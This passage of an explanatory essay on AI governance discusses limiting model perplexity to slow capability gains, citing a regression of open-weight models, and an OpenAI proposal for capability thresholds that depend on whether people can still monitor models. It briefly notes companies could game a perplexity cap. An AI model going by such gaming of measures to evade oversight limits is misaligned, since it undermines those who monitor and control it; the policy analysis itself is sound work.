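Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much a limit on perplexity would slow progress. He fitted the ECI scores of 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights to their perplexity and release date. Among models with equal perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best downloadable models overall. If companies could no longer lower their models' perplexity, they would therefore keep about 52 percent of their pace, with an interval from 35 to 75 percent.

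If that figure applied to the most advanced models, a limit on perplexity would bring a doubled rate of 32 ECI points a year down to about 17, close to the old rate of 16. That would make it a reasonable stage 2 measure. But Ivanov isn't sure his result transfers, especially since companies under such a limit would put more effort into everything it didn't cover. They could also cheat, because a model that assigned zero probability to the letter Z would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable.

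Perplexity could be more useful in stage 1, where it would help identify the cause of a jump. If a model is far above trend and its perplexity has fallen sharply, pretraining probably explains much of the gain. If its perplexity hasn't changed, the gain came from later training or from more computing when the model is used. Each company would need to compare only its own models, which avoids the problem of different tokens.

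On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, turned the idea into a proposal for all the leading companies. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026) presents the proposal as a starting point for shared safety standards and quotes its two principles. The first is "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", where superintelligence means AI far more capable than people. The second is that companies should demonstrate "sufficient safeguards" before they pass each capability threshold.

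These thresholds are levels rather than rates, so they would also apply to steady but dangerous progress. They are meant to loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, so they could be hard to tell from thresholds that companies move for convenience. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the proposal doesn't give the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or set a penalty for violations. Downes calls it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too harsh, because the company has published a measure and its own scores, but the proposal can't bind anyone until those gaps are filled.

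Perplexity alone can't show where the first limit should go. Yudkowsky pointed out in response to OpenAI's graph that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. Altman and Brockman want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. That would require a separate test of monitoring, and companies would have to agree on what counts as failing before one of their models fails.
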